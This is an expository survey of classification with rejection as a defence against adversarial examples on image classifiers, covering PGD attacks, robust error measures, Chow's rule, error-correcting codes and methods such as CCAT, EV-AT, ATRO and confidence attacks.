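# Classification with rejection as a defence against adversarial examples: abstaining versus correcting errors

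## Rejection, adversarial perturbations and error-correcting codes

In classification with rejection, a classifier may decline to assign a class to an input. This serves as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Rejecting such an input avoids a wrong answer but also gives up any chance of a right one. A rival approach treats the attacker's change as noise and tries to correct it, much as digital equipment repairs flipped bits.

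*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (Fentham, Parker and Ryan, 2023) tested a network trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which teaches a network to lose confidence under attack. The test images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker had shifted each pixel by at most 0.05 in the lightly perturbed images and at most 0.3 in the heavily perturbed ones. When the network had to classify every image, it was right on 91.2% of the lightly perturbed digits and 10.4% of the heavily perturbed ones. When it could reject images, it rejected all of both kinds at each of the three confidence thresholds tried.

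Rejection works well for the heavy digits. Out of a hundred images, it gives up about ten right answers and prevents about ninety wrong ones. For the light digits, the same policy gives up ninety-one right answers to prevent nine wrong ones. Even that may be worthwhile, depending on what happens after a rejection. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so that a person has to step in and adjust the speed, which is better than the system misreading the sign but worse than it reading the sign correctly.

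### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is the change that turns an ordinary input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) studies attackers who choose a specific wrong class in advance. Most of the defences discussed here face attackers who accept any wrong class.

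The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker move each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by up to 0.3. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, while turning nine pixels white has size 1 in L∞ but size 3 in L2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 3 could instead shift all 784 pixels by about 0.107.

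Budgets in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable, since a shift of 0.3 in every pixel has an L2 size of 8.4. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm tracks human perception exactly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can correct such an image, so rejection is the only sensible output.

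The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the image. It computes the gradient of the network's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right class, with respect to each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

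x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here y is the correct class and Π is the projection, or pulling back. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 within an L∞ budget of 0.3. Even a one-step version of the attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

PGD finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robustness. However, when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks on networks of this kind would not do much more damage, but it is weaker evidence for a defence whose gradients mislead the attack.

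An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. In an open-box attack, the attacker has access to the defended model and computes gradients on it. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, creates adversarial images against it, and uses those images on the defended model. This works because images that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task, though it is usually less effective than an open-box attack.

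Adversarial training is the main defence that does not reject anything. At each training step the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on the current network, then updates the weights so that the network assigns the perturbed images their right classes. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of the worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

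where δ is the perturbation and E the average over inputs. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way at ε = 0.3 scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest open-box attack. None of their transfer attacks brought it below 95.4%.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same training method gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images but only 45.8% under PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. Six years later, according to Chen and colleagues, exceeding 67% on that dataset was still difficult, even with the best adversarially trained models. The MNIST network's accuracy also fell sharply soon after the attacker's budget passed the 0.3 used in training. Both weaknesses make rejection attractive, since it offers a way to handle inputs that training has failed to secure.

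A classifier that can reject inputs should be tested with attacks that take rejection into account. Plain PGD raises the loss, but it may leave the network with similar confidence in two classes, and a confidence threshold would then reject the input. A competent attacker would instead look for an input that the network misclassifies with high confidence. An attack designed in this way against a particular defence, including its rejection rule, is called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original evaluations of those defences had included attempts at adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the attacks had to be tailored to each defence by hand. A low error rate under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence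 that a rejecting classifier is robust.

### When a rejection pays

A classification network usually ends in a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Practitioners treat these as class probabilities and call the largest one the network's confidence. The simplest rejection rule returns the top class if the confidence is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise returns ⊥, the symbol for "no class". *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier this way, as a classifier paired with a confidence score and a threshold.

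When a classifier can reject inputs, every outcome is correct, rejected or incorrect, and the three rates sum to 100%. The selective error is the share of wrong answers among accepted inputs. With rates of 70% correct, 20% rejected and 10% incorrect, it is 10/80, or 12.5%. Rejecting almost every input can push the selective error towards zero, so it is hard to interpret without the rejection rate.

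Chow's rule sets the threshold for rejection. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c, somewhere in between. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, while rejecting always has a loss of c. Rejecting is therefore better when p is below 1 − c, and the two choices are equally good when p = 1 − c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version for other loss functions, which rejects when the expected loss of the prediction is at least c.

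Let c be 0.2, so that five rejections incur the same loss as one error. Suppose a classifier assigns a digit probabilities of 0.7 for "4", 0.25 for "9" and 0.05 for everything else. Answering "4" has an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier should reject. If the probability of "4" were 0.88, the expected loss would be 0.12 and the classifier should answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of c to show that moving from 0.88 to 0.96 doesn't change the decision, which depends only on which side of 0.8 the probability falls, so a good rejection rule can do without exact probabilities.

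If the penalty c for rejecting is 0, the classifier may as well reject everything. With two classes the top probability is never below 1/2, so a penalty of 1/2 or more leaves no reason to reject, as Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) observe in *ATRO*. By the same reasoning, with ten classes there is no reason to reject once the penalty reaches 0.9. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison behind the rule to language models, stopping a model partway through an answer that is unlikely to be right.

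Answering the two perturbed digits from the start gives an average loss per image of 0.088 for the light digits and 0.896 for the heavy ones. If the loss from a rejection, c, lies between those figures, and each group must be answered or rejected as a whole, the best policy is to answer the light digits and reject the heavy ones. The CCAT network rejected both. At c = 0.2, rejecting instead of answering raises the loss by 0.112 per light digit and lowers it by 0.696 per heavy one. Rejecting both groups is therefore better than answering both unless more than about 86% of the attacked images are light.

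Chow's rule is optimal only for true probabilities, and a softmax output is an estimate of them. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying the rule directly to confidence scores learned from data. A common remedy is to rescale the scores so that, for example, answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this remedy is limited, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which answers are rejected first. If a wrong answer scores 0.95 and a right one 0.90, any threshold that rejects the wrong answer also rejects the right one, both before and after such rescaling. Adversarial attacks produce this kind of misordering because the attacker searches for wrong answers with high scores.

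### Two ways to count a rejection

The literature has two main measures of error under attack, and they treat rejections in opposite ways. Write f(x) for the classifier's output on a clean input x with right class y, and let x′ range over every input within distance ε of x, including x itself. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The standard robust error is

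R(ε) = E[ max over x′ of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ]

An input counts as an error if the attacker can find any x′ within budget for which the output is anything other than y, including a rejection.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, works with the more lenient measure, robust error with detection:

R⊥(ε) = E[ max( 1{ f(x) ≠ y }, max over x′ of 1{ f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ) ]

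An input now counts as an error if the classifier misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts some perturbed version and assigns it the wrong class. Rejecting a perturbed version is not an error, but rejecting a clean one has to count, since otherwise a classifier that rejects everything would have a perfect score. This measure equals the previous one for a classifier that never rejects, and is at most equal to it for any other classifier.

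Robust error with detection and standard robust error can differ by 1, the maximum possible. For example, a classifier could return the right class for every clean image and reject (output ⊥) any image that differs from a clean one, however slightly. Its robust error with detection would be 0 and its standard robust error would be 1.

Real networks come close to this. Chen and colleagues attacked a CCAT network on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its error was 0.168 when rejecting a perturbed image never counted as an error. The error rose to 0.926 when they counted rejections as errors for perturbations of up to 0.015, and to 1.000 when they raised that limit to 0.03, a tenth of the attacker's budget. The standard robust error counts rejections as errors for perturbations of up to 0.3, so it must also be 1.000.

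The appropriate measure depends on the attacker's aim. The lenient measure is reasonable if a rejected input just goes to a human reviewer who has time to check it. If the attacker gains by stopping the system from working, forcing a rejection is a successful attack, and the standard measure is more accurate. Chen and colleagues compromise between the two by penalising rejections less as the perturbation grows.

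Both measures are worst-case, using the most harmful x′ for each input separately. Many experiments, including the one behind the digit figures at the start, instead report the correct, rejected and incorrect rates on one fixed batch of attacked images. Those rates are easier to read, but they do not show how the classifier would perform against a better attack.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

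The choice between rejecting and correcting is older than neural networks. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, describes two relay computers built by Bell Telephone Laboratories. They had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three relays failed each day. The machines were self-checking, so these failures did not introduce undetected errors. But a detected failure often halted the computation, and the machines ran unattended at night and over weekends. Hamming wanted a machine that could correct the error and continue.

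An error-correcting code is a set of bit strings called codewords. A classifier that uses such a code assigns each class its own codeword. A network, or a group of networks, predicts the bits one by one, and an adversarial perturbation works by flipping some of them. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords.

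The minimum distance d determines how many errors a code is guaranteed to detect and correct. Turning one codeword into another takes at least d flips, so between 1 and d − 1 flips always leave a string that is not a codeword. The code can therefore detect up to d − 1 errors. To correct errors, the decoder picks the nearest codeword, which is certain to be the original after up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ flips (the brackets mean rounding down). Suppose t flips have hit a codeword and some other codeword is at least as near to the result. Then the two codewords are at most 2t apart, which is impossible if 2t is no more than d − 1, because any two codewords are at least d apart.

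A decoder can also do some of each. It corrects a string that lies within t flips of a codeword and rejects any other string. Suppose that up to s flips have occurred, with s at least t. The result still lies at least d − s flips from every wrong codeword, and the decoder is safe as long as this exceeds t. So a code can correct t errors while detecting s if

d ≥ t + s + 1

UC San Diego's lecture notes *Hamming Metric and the Minimum Distance* (2021) state the same rule in different notation and add the converse, that a code with a smaller d cannot give the guarantee. Hamming works through the example of d = 5. Such a code can correct two errors, correct one and detect three, or correct none and detect four. For each additional error the decoder corrects, it can detect one fewer.

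The smallest useful example has two classes, A with codeword 0000 and B with codeword 1111. Here d = 4, so the code can either detect up to three errors, or correct one error and still detect two. Suppose the input belongs to class A.

| Bits flipped | Predicted string | Decoder that only detects | Decoder that corrects one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | A, correct | A, correct |
| 1 | e.g. 0100 | rejected | A, correct |
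| 2 | e.g. 0110 | rejected | rejected |
| 3 | e.g. 1110 | rejected | B, incorrect |
| 4 | 1111 | B, incorrect | B, incorrect |

The one-flip and three-flip rows correspond to the lightly and heavily perturbed digits. Correction recovers the right class for the first but turns the second from a harmless rejection into an error. It also makes the decoder accept more meaningless inputs. Of the sixteen possible four-bit strings, the detecting decoder accepts two and the correcting decoder accepts ten, so a random string gets a class 12.5% of the time with detection and 62.5% with correction. Longer codes ease the conflict because they leave more room between codewords. Reed-Muller codes, the family that Fentham and colleagues build on, let the designer fix d in advance.

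These guarantees hold for any pattern of bit flips, including one that an attacker has chosen, which is a large part of their appeal for security. But they are stated in terms of the number of flipped bits, while the attacker's budget ε limits changes to pixels. Coding theory does not limit how many bits a given change to the pixels will flip. That number depends on the networks that predict the bits, and above all on whether a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool the others.

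## Rejecting low-confidence inputs after adversarial training

The simplest defence with rejection is to train a network adversarially and then reject any input it classifies with confidence below a threshold. The training reduces the number of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, and the threshold should catch those that remain.

Adversarially trained networks still misclassify many attacked images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, ranks them on CIFAR-10 by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's gradients while others only query it. Under the L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacks can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. This accuracy gives no credit for rejections, so it measures how well a network corrects errors without rejecting inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks compared below, trained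 only on the standard images, classify between 48% and 56% of attacked images correctly, short of Chen and colleagues' 67% mark. A rejection threshold therefore has to deal with about half of all attacked images.

### Why the order of the scores matters

A threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a network falls short by comparing it with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Let a be the network's accuracy on all inputs, and let coverage be the share of inputs it accepts. With a perfect ordering, the network makes no errors until coverage reaches a. Beyond that point it must also accept wrong answers, and its accuracy on accepted inputs is a divided by the coverage. With this ordering, a network that is right on 55% of attacked images could accept 55% of them without error,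 or 80% of them with an accuracy of about 69%. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the network's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

The analysis bounds the gap by the sum of five terms. The first comes from ambiguous inputs, which even the best classifier would sometimes get wrong. The second is any shortfall of the network relative to that classifier. The third comes from any errors in how the confidence scores rank the inputs, which can lead the network to accept the wrong ones. The fourth is the sampling error from a finite test set of n inputs, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The fifth covers imperfect optimisation and any difference between the training data and the data in use.

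An attacker can enlarge the ranking term directly, because a perturbation that changes the predicted class also changes the confidence. More test data does not prevent this. Adversarial training helps to some extent, since its loss penalises high-confidence errors more than low-confidence ones, but the loss does not compare confidence between inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the ordering of inputs by confidence improves along with accuracy.

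### What happens to the order in practice

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) ran the most systematic test so far in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They compared seven kinds of adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. For each comparison, they fixed the architecture, attack budget, training length and augmentation (random alteration of training images). They used two architectures, four kinds of augmentation and three random seeds. Every network was tested on clean images, images attacked with AutoAttack, and images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

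Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The network accepts the test images one at a time, from most to least confident. At each point, the generalised risk is the share of all test images that the network has accepted and misclassified. The AUGRC is the average of this risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Dividing by all test images, rather than only the accepted ones as selective error does, prevents one confident mistake among the first few images from dominating the score.

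The AUGRC mixes the number of errors with their order, but the definition allows the two to be separated. If e is the error rate without rejection, then

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

Here A is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first term is what would remain with a perfect ordering, and the second is due to misordering. The table applies the formula to the larger of the two architectures on CIFAR-10, with basic augmentation and AutoAttack at 8/255. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

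| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | Misordering part, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1 | 51.6 | 2.79 | 12.32 | 0.6 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3 | 53.6 | 2.96 | 11.64 | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 3.83 | 12.82 | 1.7 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 3.58 | 11.26 | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 3.48 | 11.27 | 1.7 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 | 50.4 | 3.67 | 14.03 | 1.7 |
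| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 2.20 | 10.70 | 0.7 |

AT is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack, and IKL-AT uses a refined version of that penalty. The suffix AWP means the trainer also perturbs the network's weights, which tends to make robustness carry over better to new images. TRADES-EMFF combines TRADES with a model of uncertainty. Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT.

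TRADES is the clearest example of the problem. It is 1.3 points more accurate than AT under attack but has a worse AUGRC (lower is better). IKL-AT gains 4.6 points of accuracy under attack and lowers the AUGRC there, although the part due to misordering nearly triples. On clean images, the two methods are equally accurate, but IKL-AT has an AUGRC of 3.48 against 2.79 for AT. Averaged over all four augmentations, and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT is more accurate than AT (69.9% against 68.1%) but worse at ranking its answers for rejection (an AUGRC of 8.00 against 7.85).

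To keep the error rate low, an adversarially trained network may have to reject many images that it classifies correctly. Sournac and colleagues measured the share of attacked images that each network could accept while keeping risk, the error rate among accepted images, at 5%. The networks were trained with AugMix, an augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image. TRADES-AWP could accept 26% of the attacked images, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. All three classify about half of the attacked images correctly, so each could have accepted more than half at the same risk if its confidence scores had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one.

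They conclude that under attack, uncertainty no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Their own AUROC figures don't support a claim that strong. For IKL-AT with basic augmentation, a right answer has lower uncertainty than a wrong one 81% of the time on clean images and 93% of the time under AutoAttack, and the other CIFAR-10 networks show the same pattern. This is probably because AutoAttack only needs to change the predicted class, so it can stop just past the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low and a threshold works well.

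PGD keeps raising the loss after the class has changed, which makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. In the same benchmark, a 100-step PGD attack fooled IKL-AT on about 4 percentage points fewer images than AutoAttack did. But with Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a patch of each image, IKL-AT's AUGRC was worse under PGD (14.06) than under AutoAttack (12.14). By the formula above, the misordering part is 2.4 under AutoAttack and roughly 6 under PGD. The usual ranking of attacks by strength therefore doesn't hold once a classifier can reject, and a threshold tested only against AutoAttack will look better than it is. Neither attack is designed around the rejection rule, so an adaptive attack could do more damage than either.

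### Evidential adversarial training

Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) tries to keep the network's confidence stable under attack as well as its predicted class. For each class c, the network outputs a non-negative number eᶜ, the evidence for that class. Adding 1 gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

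aᶜ = eᶜ + 1,  S = sum of all aᶜ,  pᶜ = aᶜ / S

The parameters behave like counts of past observations. Their total S measures the amount of evidence, and the averages pᶜ are the class probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes and all the evidence is for "cat". With 90 units of evidence, the probability of "cat" is 91/100. With 9 units it is 10/19, or about 53%, and with none, every class has a probability of 10%.

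The rejection rule uses the entropy of these probabilities:

u(x) = −Σ pᶜ log pᶜ

Entropy is low when one class has almost all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the three cases above it is 0.50, 1.73 and 2.30 (with natural logarithms). The network rejects an input if u(x) exceeds a threshold, so with a threshold of 1 it would accept the first case and reject the other two.

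Each training step begins with a clean image. One loss rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others. The trainer then runs PGD on the image to search for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the parameters aᶜ, rather than one that produces a wrong class as in the usual attack. This search doesn't require the right label, since it compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its output on the clean one. A second loss, the alignment loss, measures the same change, and the trainer updates the weights to reduce the first loss plus 20 times the second.

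The logarithms make it possible to bound relative changes in the class probabilities. If no log aᶜ changes by more than ρ, every aᶜ changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, and every class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, a probability can rise by at most about 22% in relative terms. The entropy then changes only slightly, so the decision to accept or reject can change only for inputs near the threshold. This guarantee is conditional, because training reduces the drift in log aᶜ but doesn't prove a limit on it for a new image. The alignment loss also trains the network to respond to a perturbed image as it does to the clean one, so a confident mistake on a clean image remains a confident mistake when the image is perturbed. CCAT instead trains the network to have low confidence under attack.

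On CIFAR-10 with the larger architecture, EV-AT averages 71.8% accuracy over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations, against 70.3% for TRADES-AWP, the best earlier method by this combined measure. Its AUGRC is also lower, at 6.52 against 7.68. As the table shows, EV-AT has higher clean accuracy than IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP, and its misordering is close to that of plain AT. Little of the gain comes from resisting more attacks, since both of those methods have slightly higher accuracy under attack. The gains also hold for L2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, where the average AUGRC is 2.49 for EV-AT and 3.56 for IKL-AT.

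Results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. With basic augmentation, EV-AT has lower accuracy under attack than IKL-AT (27.8% compared with 30.8%) and a worse average AUGRC (18.02 compared with 17.52). With Cutout, EV-AT has the better average AUGRC, at 16.96 compared with 17.95. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied images, EV-AT again does better than IKL-AT, though both classify fewer than one in five attacked images correctly.

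Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, with AugMix on CIFAR-10. Without the alignment loss, accuracy under attack fell from 56% to 1%, so this loss provides nearly all the robustness. Replacing the special attack on the evidence with an ordinary attack on the class barely changed accuracy and slightly improved AUGRC, from 6.67 to 6.38. EV-AT also perturbs the weights during training, as the AWP methods do. Without this, its accuracy under attack dropped to 50.0%, below the 52.2% of plain AT.

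Part of EV-AT's lead also comes from its rejection score. When Sournac and colleagues made every method use predictive entropy, EV-AT's AUGRC on clean images with Cutout worsened from 2.64 to 2.85, level with TRADES-EMFF, while the other methods' scores stayed the same. Under the 100-step PGD attack, EV-AT's AUGRC was 13.14, slightly better than TRADES-AWP's 13.41. EV-AT is still the best all-round method in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but its advantage is small against an attack that produces confident errors.

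### Training the rejection rule itself

An earlier method, adversarial training with a rejection option (ATRO), uses a separate rejection function instead of a confidence threshold. It trains a classifier f together with a rejection function r, and rejects an input when r is zero or negative. Training sets the losses for errors and rejections as in Chow's rule, and minimises the worst loss that any perturbation within budget can cause. The simulated attacker can therefore raise the loss by forcing a rejection as well as by causing an error. Since this loss jumps between fixed values and gives no useful gradient, Kato and colleagues train on a piecewise linear upper bound.

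ATRO was tested on classifying CIFAR-10 images as airplane or not, with c = 0.3. Under an L∞ attack of 8/255, its error was 16.7%, against 32.7% for a network with the rejection option but no adversarial training. Both rejected about 4% of images. About half of ATRO's rejections stopped a wrong answer, compared with a third of the other network's. But airplanes make up only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so unless the test set was rebalanced, a classifier that always answered "not an airplane" would have had an error of 10% under any attack.

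ATRO also shows that a learned rejection rule can fail together with the classifier. On a small tabular dataset, a simpler ATRO model trained at a budget of 0.001, with c = 0.2, rejected 18% of inputs without an attack and 15% under an attack of 0.01. Under an attack of 0.1, its error was 55%, but it rejected no inputs.

### Attacks on the confidence

An attacker can also corrupt a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built such an attack, called ACE. It uses the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class to alter the pixels, lowering the confidence if the prediction is right and raising it if the prediction is wrong. When a step would change the predicted class, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to fifteen times. Accuracy stays exactly the same, so monitoring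 accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

ACE was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On EfficientNetB0, a network with 77.7% accuracy, an open-box attack with a budget of 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale, raised the selective error averaged over all coverages from 0.069 to 0.553. This average would be about 0.558 if every wrong answer ranked above every right one in confidence, so the attack came close to reversing the order completely. A user who accepted only the 20% most confident predictions would have received almost entirely wrong answers.

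Transfer attacks did less damage, but still a lot. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten substitute networks and the same budget to raise EfficientNetB0's average selective error to 0.185. The average selective error of ResNet50, which has the same design as the substitutes, rose from 0.070 to 0.437. They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to accept. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 65% of images with a selective error of 0.12%. Under an open-box attack with a budget of 0.005, its selective error at the same coverage rose to 7.96%.

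Averaging several networks gave some protection. At a budget of 0.0005, an ensemble of ten ResNet50s had an average selective error of 0.134, half that of a single ResNet50. Most of this benefit disappeared at a budget of 0.005, where the ensemble's error was 0.511 and the single network's was 0.555. ACE is limited in practice because the attacker must know which predictions are correct. An attacker with a simpler aim doesn't need to know this. For example, raising the confidence of every loan approval and lowering that of every refusal may be enough to bankrupt a lender.

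An attacker can make a classifier with a fixed confidence threshold reject inputs it classifies correctly by lowering its confidence on them. Robust error with detection does not count these rejections as errors, so an attack like ACE could make a system useless without changing its score on that measure.

The evidence on whether adversarial training protects against such attacks is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained EfficientNetB0. At a budget of 0.0005, its average selective error was 0.145, against 0.292 for the ordinary version. At 0.005, its error was 0.570, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 0.553. However, this network was trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained to withstand attacks.

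Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about adversarially trained networks in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They argue that adversarial training limits attacks on confidence in both directions, and they tested 23 robust networks from RobustBench with 150-step PGD attacks that either raised or lowered the entropy of the networks' predictions.

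Part of their argument concerns attacks that make a network too confident. Take a problem with two classes, where the true probability of one class is p and an attacker can move the network's output by at most b. Ordinary training leads the network towards the output p. Adversarial training leads it towards

q = p − b(2p − 1)

For p = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the output is 0.74. Adversarially trained networks are therefore less confident than the true probabilities warrant, and an attacker must raise their confidence by more to reach a high value. A threshold chosen for an ordinary network would reject more inputs than intended. If b were below one half and the same for every input, the formula would preserve the order of the inputs, so the loss of confidence would not change which ones a recalibrated threshold rejects. The order can change only because some inputs are easier to move than others.

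An attacker may be able to force a network to reject an input even without being able to change the predicted class. With two classes, changing the prediction requires passing through the point of greatest uncertainty, where both probabilities are 0.5, so a network whose prediction never changes within the perturbation budget never reaches that point. But rejection thresholds are usually well above 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8, an attacker who lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.7 forces a rejection while the predicted class stays the same.

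## Training a classifier to lose confidence under attack

Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the same label as the clean one. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced CCAT, which instead uses a label that becomes less certain as the perturbation grows. The classifier can then reject attacked images when its confidence falls below a threshold.

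CCAT was designed to stop attacks of sizes and norms not used in training. Adversarial training often fails against attacks slightly larger than those it was trained on, and Stutz and colleagues suggest that this happens because confident answers extrapolate badly. A "2" that changes enough becomes a "7", so a network cannot correctly stay confident in "2" in every direction. But a uniform output, with equal confidence in every class, can extend to any region without contradiction. They gradually blended an MNIST "2" into a "7" and found that an adversarially trained network gave high-confidence answers throughout, even on blends that made no sense as digits. The CCAT network's output quickly became almost uniform, and its confidence rose again only near the "7".

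### The attack, the label and the threshold

Half of each training batch consists of clean images and half of attacked ones. For the attacked half, the trainer searches for the perturbation that gives some wrong class as much confidence as possible:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of fₖ(x + δ)

where fₖ is the network's confidence in class k. Unlike plain PGD, this attack looks for images that would get past the threshold. It runs for 40 steps, keeping a step only if it raises the objective and otherwise reducing the step size.

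The label for the attacked image is a mixture:

ỹ = λ(δ) · one-hot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) / |C|

Here one-hot(y) puts all the probability on the right class y, |C| is the number of classes, and λ(δ) is a number between 0 and 1. With ten classes, λ = 1 gives the ordinary label, where the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. At λ = 0.5, the target is 0.55 for the right class and 0.05 for each of the others. At λ = 0, every class has a target of 0.1, so the label doesn't indicate which class is right.

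The size of the perturbation determines λ:

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

The exponent ρ controls how fast λ falls. Stutz and colleagues set it to 10, so λ falls steeply. The table applies the formula to MNIST, with ten classes and a training budget of 0.3.

| Size of perturbation (L∞) | λ | Target for the right class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
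| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 or more | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The correct class has the highest target probability until the perturbation reaches the full budget, but that probability is already low at a sixth of the budget.

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold using only clean data, so that the network accepts 99% of the images it classifies correctly in a held-out set. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this gave a threshold of about 0.6. If a network matched its training targets exactly, its confidence would fall below 0.6 once a perturbation exceeded about 6% of the maximum size used in training. For SVHN that is 0.0017, less than half a step on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

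Stutz and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case, the new label removes a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two inputs from different classes lie exactly one attack budget apart, and the first makes up 70% of the data. Ordinary adversarial training uses both classes as targets at both points, so its lowest possible error is 30%, reached by always predicting the more common class. CCAT's target is a uniform output when an attack moves one input onto the other, so the clean labels determine the prediction at each point and the error is zero. More generally, if the first input has probability p, the error is zero whenever λ(ε) is below both p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p.

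This lowers the network's confidence even on clean inputs. When λ(ε) = 0, the formulas in the proof give the best CCAT network 85% confidence in the right class at the common input and 65% at the rare one. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore reject the rare input even without an attack.

### Results against seen and unseen attacks

In experiments published in 2020, Stutz and colleagues used only L∞ attacks in training, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They compared CCAT with standard adversarial training (AT) on the same mix of clean and attacked images, and let both networks reject inputs under the same 99% rule. They then attacked each network with many methods, most of them adapted to maximise confidence in a wrong class, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. For each image, they counted only the most confident wrong answer from any attack.

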